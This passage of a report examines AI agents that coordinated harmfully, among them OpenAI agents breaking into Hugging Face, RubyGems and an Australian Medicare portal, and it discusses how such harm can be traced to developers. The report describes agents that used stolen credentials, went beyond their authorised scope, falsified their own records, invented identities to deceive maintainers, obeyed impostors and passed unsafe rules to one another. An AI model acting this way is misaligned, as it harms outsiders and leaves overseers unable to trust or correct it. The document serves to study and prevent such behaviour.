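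About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder passed on its notes. The new agent decided to delegate and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

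But it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. By 11 July it was issuing only about 5% of assignments, and others had become more active. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers quickly became an important coordinator and, along with several others, assigned agents to different parts of the attack. Activity fell after the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, but so many other agents stopped with them that it is hard to know how much the group depended on the coordinators.

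The first coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments for the group, which would often ruin those agents' own chances of passing. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already worthless and that the result could help hundreds of others. The agent that had agreed decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

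The agents also developed shared rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to object to a plan, and some files had an "owner", the only agent supposed to change them. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, a teammate checked how long agents had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after nobody objected. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, got no answer and carried on.

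On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. At least 19 published the keys needed to verify their signatures. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in at least 96 of about 1,300 records.

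Under the wider definition that Hammond and colleagues use, this was collusion, because OpenAI did not want its agents to cooperate in this way.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But in the period they studied, the group never found the general method of cheating the test that it was looking for. The researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

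### Why did so many agents join?

The agents were trying to get a passing score on the test. OpenAI disagrees with Wijk and colleagues about how the agents thought breaking into Hugging Face would help.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions. It describes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward without doing the task properly.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained through the assigned flaw. They hoped material on Hugging Face would help them understand and fool the scorer.

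As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up this check. If they are right, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that did not exist, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the AI chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This favours the team's explanation, but OpenAI's probably fits many of the agents too. The team had no time to check the labels closely, and the two motives are often hard to separate. Under either explanation, the agents used other people's accounts to get a better score, with no apparent aim of harming the owners.

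Agents also usually shared their discoveries with one another, including ones that did not help with their own tasks. Of the 100 sampled, 21 mentioned helping other agents as a reason for joining the attack, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. These reasons were much less common than interest in the scorer, but the attack depended on agents sharing what they found.

OpenAI thinks this habit came from training. It teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it found that in rare cases they had learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was off. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

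OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when allowed to reason for longer. This gave agents with impossible tasks more time to look for other options.

### The agents that held back

Agents in the test had instructions to use only the assigned flaw. Many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found such statements often, but they sampled only 10 to 30 records, so the exact share of agents that understood is unknown.

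This recognition rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets and concluded that this was malicious activity. A second agent discovered that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept using stolen credentials.

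Another agent found email credentials in the Modal customer's environment and considered emailing the researcher who owned a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board to consent or veto. An agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), and the email was dropped. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the 14 exposed credentials and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Its veto protected the researcher from a misleading email, but it did not similarly object to the group's use of other people's accounts.

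No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few instead posted their concerns to the message board, which only other agents read.

### How far can the findings be trusted?

The test was unusual in that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, many tasks were impossible, and tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some for days. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public products. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. But if the results are roughly right, the incident is weak evidence of how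 often a customer's agent would behave this way.

Safeguards in OpenAI's public products could not protect the Hugging Face users whose accounts the agents used, because those agents were running in an internal test. Besides the research model, the break-in involved agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data.

The outside team had only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. It began with about 80 agents' records and finished with about 1,300, and it learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of them. METR took no payment, but the team used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the team's report. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

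They also agreed not to assess how far the breach extended or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and their remit excluded the notes in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. Their work is therefore not an independent check on OpenAI's claims about the data its agents reached. However, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face investigated its own systems separately.

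Another problem is that AI did much of the analysis, because many of the records were too long for a person to read. The team used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description, and the reviewing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they cannot rule it out. Their conclusions about motives and the quality of the coordination are therefore less certain than the basic facts of the break-in, which Hugging Face could compare with its own logs.

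## Do agents coordinate harmfully without being told to?

Agents sometimes coordinate harmfully without being told to, but the Hugging Face break-in is the only publicly documented case in which hundreds did so against an outsider. The other evidence comes from smaller incidents and from experiments, many of which involved one agent at a time. This evidence suggests that models from more than one developer will go beyond the limits set for a hard task, and that agents readily use what other agents leave for them. It is much less clear how often these two behaviors occur together.

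### One agent with several invented identities

In the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident involving agents given a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

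Most of the 19 actions came from one agent based on Mythos 5. It apparently mistook a public open-source project for part of the challenge and tried to add malicious code to it. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, were real people with no connection to the test. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had checked it. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it delayed the second post so it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

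A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour had gone on for three days before AISI noticed it.

One agent was behind all the identities, so this was not collusion between agents. The maintainer might have seen no difference, since two strangers who vouch for each other look the same whether one agent or two are writing. The difference matters more for prevention, because cutting off contact between agents would not have stopped an agent working alone.

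The agent may not have understood that it was deceiving real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI could not establish what the agent had understood, or when.

### Agents that shared an account

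The AISI tests also produced some genuine coordination. AISI ran many agents at once and meant them to work separately. One agent left the credentials for its GitHub account in a public place, and later agents found them and used the account. AISI reports that an agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge.

Accounts differ on whether the agent meant to share its credentials. iTnews reports that it exposed them deliberately so that other agents could use them. NeuralTrust, a security company, says the agent had put them there for its own purposes and others came across them. It adds that some of the later agents thought they had found a "competitor", while others recognised another copy of the same model. Either way, the agents went on to share the account, and one wrote rules for the others to follow.

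This is a second, much smaller example of case 3, coordination that nobody asked for. It resembles the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another. Because it involved a different developer's model, the behavior is less likely to come only from how OpenAI trained its research model.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. AISI had also not told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. These conditions explain much of this behavior, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

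Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that other commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models. That explanation fits AISI poorly, since it sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. *Deviant Machines*, a study of AI incidents by Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) of Georgetown University, reports that the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they could reach real systems. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

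As far as is known, the agents in these incidents did not coordinate with one another. An agent working alone can therefore breach an organisation or, if it publishes software, affect many machines.

In a legal comparison of the disclosures, Mondaq warns against treating them as the same failure. OpenAI's agents escaped through a vulnerability, Anthropic had configured its tests wrongly, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. All three cases occurred under unusually permissive test conditions, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

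### Would other models do it?

AISI followed up with a larger experiment that tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each agent had a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a record of earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how often the agents tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

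Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The behaviour therefore occurs in models from more than one developer, though the rates differ widely.

The low rates may understate the risk. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and they might act differently without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead overstate the risk. In 89% of samples it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it thought the target was real.

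Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

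An agent's answers about right and wrong therefore poorly predict what it will do during a hard task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it carry on. They could not examine how the developers had trained the models, so this is only a likely explanation.

The experiment tested each agent alone, so it cannot show whether a group would behave better or worse. One of OpenAI's agents gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue attacking Hugging Face, which suggests that a group could behave worse. But another agent in that group vetoed a deceptive email.

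### Whom do agents obey, and what do they leak?

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on agents in everyday surroundings. The team gave six agents email accounts and access to files and Discord, a chat service. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

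The agents obeyed almost anyone whose request looked harmless. A researcher told an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, that he urgently needed some information. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash gave him the text of nine.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the researchers had planted sensitive details. Jarvis refused to give an outsider the owner's Social Security number. But when the outsider asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it without removing the Social Security number, bank account number or medical details.

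The agents were also bad at recognising their owners. When a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner, Ash noticed the deception at first, but in a new private chat it accepted the impostor, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control. This is closest to case 2, the hijacking of someone else's agent. An agent hijacked this way could also expose any mailbox it controls.

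In all these examples a person was exploiting an agent. None of the published cases shows the agents deciding together to take someone's data.

### What spread from one agent to another?

Unsafe instructions could spread between agents without a person passing them on. One researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to adopt a "constitution", a set of rules that the researcher could later change. Under the changed rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash shared and explained it, though nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues show that the rules reached another agent, Jarvis, but not that Jarvis obeyed them.

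Caution also spread between agents. A researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. Their owner later reminded both to check their email but did not ask them to compare experiences. They posted summaries of what they had been doing, and Doug read Mira's and warned that the request looked like social engineering. Mira accepted the warning and decided to refuse such requests from that researcher in future.

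Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both dismissed it as a trick and praised each other for spotting it. But they had checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which a real impostor would have controlled. The second agent's agreement added almost no evidence, because both agents trusted the same account.

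In another test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days and also designed a system for coordinating their work, which the researcher had not requested. The only harm was the use of computing power that their owner had to supply. But the test shows that a group of agents can take on new goals after a person has started it on something else.

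The study's main weakness is that people started most of what the agents did. When left alone, the agents usually waited for instructions, partly because the scheduling software was unreliable. The researchers were looking for individual examples of failure, so they give no failure rates. Not every attack worked. Across more than 14 variations, one agent refused to pass malicious instructions to others or to obey false claims of authority.

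### What experiments on prices show

The strongest experimental evidence that agents collude without instructions concerns prices. Ghaemi's 2026 survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, covers studies in which agents compete in simulated markets. In a typical experiment, two or more agents sell similar products, set a price in each round and see what their rivals charge. Ghaemi reports that in studies by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer and by Keppo and others, such agents kept prices 15 to 25% above the competitive level without communicating.

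Pricing agents learn to coordinate by trial and error. One agent tries a higher price and keeps it if its rival does the same. If the rival undercuts it, the agent lowers its own price in retaliation. Both learn that undercutting leads to a price war, so they leave prices high. The arrangement is stable between two agents, weaker among three or four, and difficult to sustain with five or more, because each extra seller might undercut the others.

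Two other studies in the survey found different forms of collusion. In experiments by Lin and others, agents that could sell several products divided the market by each specialising in certain ones, and the pattern lasted for hundreds of rounds. The agents had instructions to maximise profit but none to avoid competition. Agrawal and others let agents in an auction chat with one another. The agents formed cartels, took turns winning and punished members that broke the agreement.

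Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, and the agents' only goal was profit. Still, the experiments and the findings from German petrol stations are together good evidence that software can learn to cooperate at customers' expense.

Collusion among pricing agents is only weak evidence that agents would take over accounts. A seller is normally allowed to set its own prices, so an agent can collude without entering anything that belongs to someone else. Taking over a stranger's mailbox requires unauthorized access, which the pricing agents never had to attempt.

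The finding about group size probably doesn't apply here either. Rival sellers struggle to collude in large groups because any one of them can gain by cutting its price. OpenAI's agents had little to gain by keeping a stolen credential to themselves, and a credential that one agent found could help hundreds of others. A larger group of agents with the same goal may therefore be more dangerous.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

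Some writers would object to calling the behaviour of OpenAI's agents collusion. They would argue that copies of one model given an impossible task are a single faulty system running many times, and that the fault lies with whoever set the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". The term evokes a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, and it does not imply a conspiracy.

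Lemieux and Abouzeid call such systems "deviant, not criminal" because "crime" implies an intent that they think the systems lack. They also dislike "misalignment", the usual term among AI developers, because it directs attention to the model and away from the platforms and victims. They call an agent deviant if it breaks a rule that somebody holds, and they think anyone who uses the word must say whose rule it broke.

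The objection is fairly strong. Copies working for one company fit only the wider definition of collusion, and the word can make the software sound responsible when people chose the task, the access and the safeguards.

It is wrong to treat copies of a model as a single actor, because they can act differently and influence one another, whether or not they have intentions in the human sense. Doug and Mira used the same model and received the same request, yet one refused and the other complied, until a warning from the one that refused changed what the other would do. OpenAI's agents assigned work to one another and vetoed one another's plans.

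Calling behaviour collusion also doesn't establish how serious it is. Campedelli would class two agents as merely deviant if they colluded to distort prices in an online marketplace without clearly breaking a law, whereas a single agent can break into a computer system without colluding with anyone.

Someone whose private messages have been copied is equally exposed whether the agents colluded or followed a bad instruction too literally, and the company running the agents had the same reason to prevent it. Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise separate who should prevent such behaviour from who is to blame for it. They would judge an agent's behaviour by the means it uses, because prevention has to work before anyone knows the outcome. The code that AISI's agent submitted did no damage, but only because a maintainer rejected it.

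Whether the agents were in contact matters for prevention. Controls on their communication might help if they were, but would do nothing if ten thousand copies made the same mistake independently. In that case, the company would have to change the task, the model or the agents' access.

### Agents from different developers

Case 4 has the least evidence. There is no good published evidence that agents from different companies have jointly taken over accounts or extracted personal data without a person arranging it.

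The main studies had little chance of finding harmful coordination between agents from different developers. Both models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. AISI tested models from more than one developer, but NeuralTrust describes the account-sharing as contact between copies of the same model. Shapira and colleagues put their Kimi agents on one chat server and their Claude agents on another, and Järviniemi and colleagues tested their agents one at a time.

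There are some reasons for concern. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes attack outsiders when working alone, so a mixed group could contain several agents that would do the same. The criminal group CyberCartel reportedly combined models from three companies, which suggests that different models can work together on an attack if someone organises them. The market experiments show that agents with different owners can cooperate against a third party.

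In one small episode, agents with different owners reacted to one another in public. The agent Ash deleted a record of a password at a researcher's request, then wrote about it on Moltbook, the social network for agents. An agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for "credential theft", a reaction that was, if anything, protective. The password was fictional, and nobody has reported which developer's model the other agent used.

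Agents in case 4 might also cause harm without planning to cooperate. Jarvis gave away its owner's details because it answered an ordinary-looking request too fully, and a shopping assistant could make the same mistake with a retailer's agent. But the outsider who deceived Jarvis was a person. To find out whether agents would extract such details from one another, researchers would need to give agents from several developers different owners and planted personal data, then let them interact without human prompting.

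## How can harm be traced to an agent and the company behind it?

Investigators trace harm to an agent by matching the records of the service it entered with those of the company that ran it, because one set is rarely enough. In three cases from 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, the affected organisations could not identify the company responsible from their own logs, and one had not noticed the intrusion.

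An investigator has to establish which account or machine acted, which agent was using it, and which company developed and operated that agent. Suppose an email provider discovers that someone copied 3,000 messages overnight. Its log shows the account and the network address of the machine that connected, but not whether a person, a simple script or an agent was in control. The address may belong to a cloud company that rents servers to thousands of customers, in which case the provider needs the cloud company to name its customer, and the customer to say which agent was running. The underlying model may have been developed by yet another company.

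These facts can serve as evidence for legal attribution, but they do not make anyone liable by themselves. What a victim must prove in court is a separate matter.

### Why the trail breaks

When an agent uses someone else's account, its actions can be traced to the wrong person. When OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face tokens in July, the activity appeared under those people's accounts. According to OpenAI, one agent also used a forged token to download a private file from a Hugging Face user's account, working from an environment it had taken over at the cloud company Modal. That environment belonged to a Modal customer outside OpenAI, so an investigator who traced the download no further might have suspected that customer.

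Agents may also be gone before anyone looks for them. OpenAI gave each run its own container, a temporary computing environment, so there may be no computer to seize afterwards. Investigators then have to rely on what other systems recorded. The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast the agent. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store.

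Harm is also harder to trace when agents split the work. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use, so no single agent's record contained both the discovery and everything that followed. The agents also shared one credential for the software store, so a log entry showing that credential could not by itself identify which agent had used it. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, a few days before the break-in.

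### Matching the Hugging Face evidence

The break-in was linked to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in someone's account on another online service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

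It is very unlikely that an unrelated intruder would have the same stolen credentials, use the same storage account and leave a trace of OpenAI's internal store. The matching credentials alone would not have been enough to identify the intruder, since two intruders can steal the same password. Someone else could also have used the storage account, because its login details were already public. OpenAI's later reconstruction of what its agents did makes the link to OpenAI about as firm as such evidence gets.

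The companies recognised the connection on the day they compared these details. They might have found it sooner if each had shared a list of suspicious accounts and credentials when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, though OpenAI had not yet discovered its part of the evidence then.

### The RubyGems packages

Tracing took much longer at RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported at the time that it was unclear what the attackers had tried to steal. Some packages collected information from UK local government websites, which puzzled security companies because that information was public.

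Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to agents inside OpenAI. They had no access to OpenAI's records and worked mainly from the packages. A detection tool classified the samples they tested as entirely AI-generated. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as the author.

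Those clues are weaker evidence than they seem. An AI detector can't identify whose model wrote something, and anyone can put "oai" in a package name, including someone who wants to blame OpenAI.

A comparison with an earlier case was more useful. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI visited the wiki. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

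The RubyGems agents retrieved 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Most of their other files were different but similar in kind, and both groups fetched files in the same way. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this resemblance the most convincing evidence. The resemblance is harder to fake than a name, particularly since the packages appeared months before anyone published an analysis of the wiki.

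OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents went through RubyGems to get online. It described their tasks as "benign" and the information they collected as public. This happened during a training run, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026).

That statement does not cover another finding by Kitts and colleagues, that agents had tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys, which would have been an attempt at account takeover. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems told the researchers the method could have worked in limited circumstances, but that extensive reviews had found no sign of anyone using it successfully. There is therefore good evidence that the agents tried to steal the keys, but not that they succeeded. OpenAI's records of the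 agents' reasoning might explain why they tried, but outsiders can't read those records.

Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison thought OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own logs or found it and kept quiet, and he considered both possibilities bad.

In a statement responding to the wiki report, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (models acting in ways their developers do not intend) largely as a research question to discuss in publications. It had handled Hugging Face as a security incident, which meant contacting the victim. A company that treats an intrusion as a research question may not tell the people affected, even if it has all the evidence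 it needs.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the victim did not suspect anything, so it had no reason to investigate. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent needed no private account or password, so there was no stolen login to trace.

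Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline that draws on documents tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and several security bodies did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

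Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email after agent breached health* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the US date of the breach. OpenAI had documented its agent's actions at least 29 days before it sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but said that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

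OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Albanese likewise said the portal held non-sensitive Medicare information. The case is therefore good evidence that a victim may depend on the developer to learn of an intrusion, though not of personal data theft. It was disputed whether the agent had written files to a government server, but OpenAI acknowledged in its email that the agent had created a small test file there and read it back. Australia also began its own forensic investigation, without which the account of the damage would come largely from the company that caused it.

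OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, including cases in which models had used publicly exposed login credentials. It generally withholds the names of those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. A person whose credentials an agent used may therefore not find out unless OpenAI or the service contacts them directly.

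Outside researchers can only partly trace agent activity to the company behind it. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found unexpected agent activity on several US government websites but could not firmly tie all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed incidents involving the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was still investigating an attempted hack of the Education Department's website, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

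### What should a record contain?

In a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, the legal writer Anita Srinivasan proposes creating a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.

Suppose a recruiter asks Company X's agent A to find phone numbers for ten job candidates. Agent A passes the work to Company Y's agent B, which passes part of it to Company Z's agent C. Agent C uses a leaked password to enter a doctor's mailbox and copies three candidates' numbers from her messages.

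Without a handoff log, the doctor's email provider sees only a login from a rented server with the correct password. If the server's owner cooperates, the login may be traceable to Company Z. But Z can say its agent only followed instructions, Y can say its agent asked for public information, and X may never have known that agent C was involved. The doctor has no record to check these claims against.

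With a log, she could ask for these entries:

| Agent | Instruction it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A (Company X) | The recruiter wants ten phone numbers | Asked B to search public pages only |
| B (Company Y) | Search public pages for ten numbers | Found seven, then sent C three names and a leaked password |
| C (Company Z) | Use the password to find three numbers | Entered the mailbox and returned three numbers |

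The table shows that agent B ignored the limit and supplied the password, and that agent C used it without the mailbox owner's permission. The companies now have much less room to argue about what happened, so their dispute is about what they should have prevented. The table doesn't determine how they should share the costs.

The company names in the log must also be verifiable. Otherwise, like the "oai" labels on the RubyGems packages, they don't prove which company is responsible. Company Y could hold a secret digital key and publish a matching key that others can use to check its agent's signature. OpenAI's agents created their own signatures in July, but those only tied messages to a key that an agent had made for itself, so an outsider couldn't use them to identify the responsible company.

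The agents must not be able to rewrite the log. A separate system can record each message as it passes through, along with a short digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. This exposes tampering if someone keeps a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint, but it can't detect entries that were false when they were written.

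Tampering is a realistic concern. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to alter their records, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw. Wijk and colleagues, however, found small falsifications in some of the records they studied. Both findings could be true if OpenAI kept separate versions of the records and the agents could reach only some of them. Investigators would need to know which version they had.

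In July, the agents passed credentials through a software store that OpenAI had never meant them to use for messages, so even a complete log of official handoffs would have left out much of their coordination. Companies therefore also need to log activity on shared systems and give each agent its own credential.

### Where the standards stand

Several of the technical pieces exist, but the link from an agent to a legally responsible company is still weak. Srinivasan described the state of the work in June 2026:

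- NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February and made agent identity a core research priority. Its concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards for groups of agents, which is an early step towards a standard.
- OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for software records, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, their use of tools and their decision points. Companies that follow the conventions can compare records more easily.
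- Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework aimed specifically at AI agents.

She concluded that a legal requirement to use such infrastructure was still missing. She also argued that agents must be identifiable first, because even a complete log cannot lead to a developer if the agents in it are anonymous.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that by November 2026 the tools had matured but the same gap remained. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with rules that software checks as the agent acts. They are advocating their own design, and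 they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

### Privacy, cost and criminals

A detailed log can itself expose personal data. Fortune (2026) reported that agents sent so many requests to Vanderbilt University's website that its public statistics page displayed their queries, including one user's access key. A central store of agents' instructions and results could reveal far more, such as medical questions or private messages.

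Companies can reduce this risk by leaving passwords out of logs, restricting access and storing a fingerprint of a message instead of its text. The fingerprint can later confirm whether a disputed copy is genuine, but only if someone kept a copy. Deleting logs quickly also protects privacy but makes harm harder to trace. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If the company had deleted the agent's records after 30 days, its review might have found nothing.

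Cost is also a reasonable objection, especially for small developers. Groups of agents produce enormous numbers of records, and someone has to search them after an incident. A company could save money by keeping full entries only for handoffs, uses of credentials and actions on outside systems, since most of an agent's intermediate steps affect nobody else. Common formats such as OpenTelemetry's should also reduce the expense. Keeping records would still cost something, but poor records create extra work, and in the RubyGems case part of it fell to volunteers and outside researchers.

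The objection about criminals is harder to answer, because a fraudster will not register his agents and may steal the identity of one that belongs to an honest company. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge participants outside their framework as a limit, and propose that organisations admit only registered agents. That could work where a service expects agents, such as a bank that lets customers' assistants check balances, but an agent that logs in with a stolen password can look like a person using a browser.

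Registration would still help with companies that make mistakes and aren't trying to hide. OpenAI cooperated with Hugging Face once it recognised its agents' activity, and a verified identity might have put the two companies in contact sooner. However, the agents were never supposed to reach Hugging Face and used other people's credentials when they did, so they would have been unlikely to identify themselves. For agents like these, the company's own records are likely to be more useful for tracing harm than any public registry.

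## Who has to pay when several agents cause the harm?

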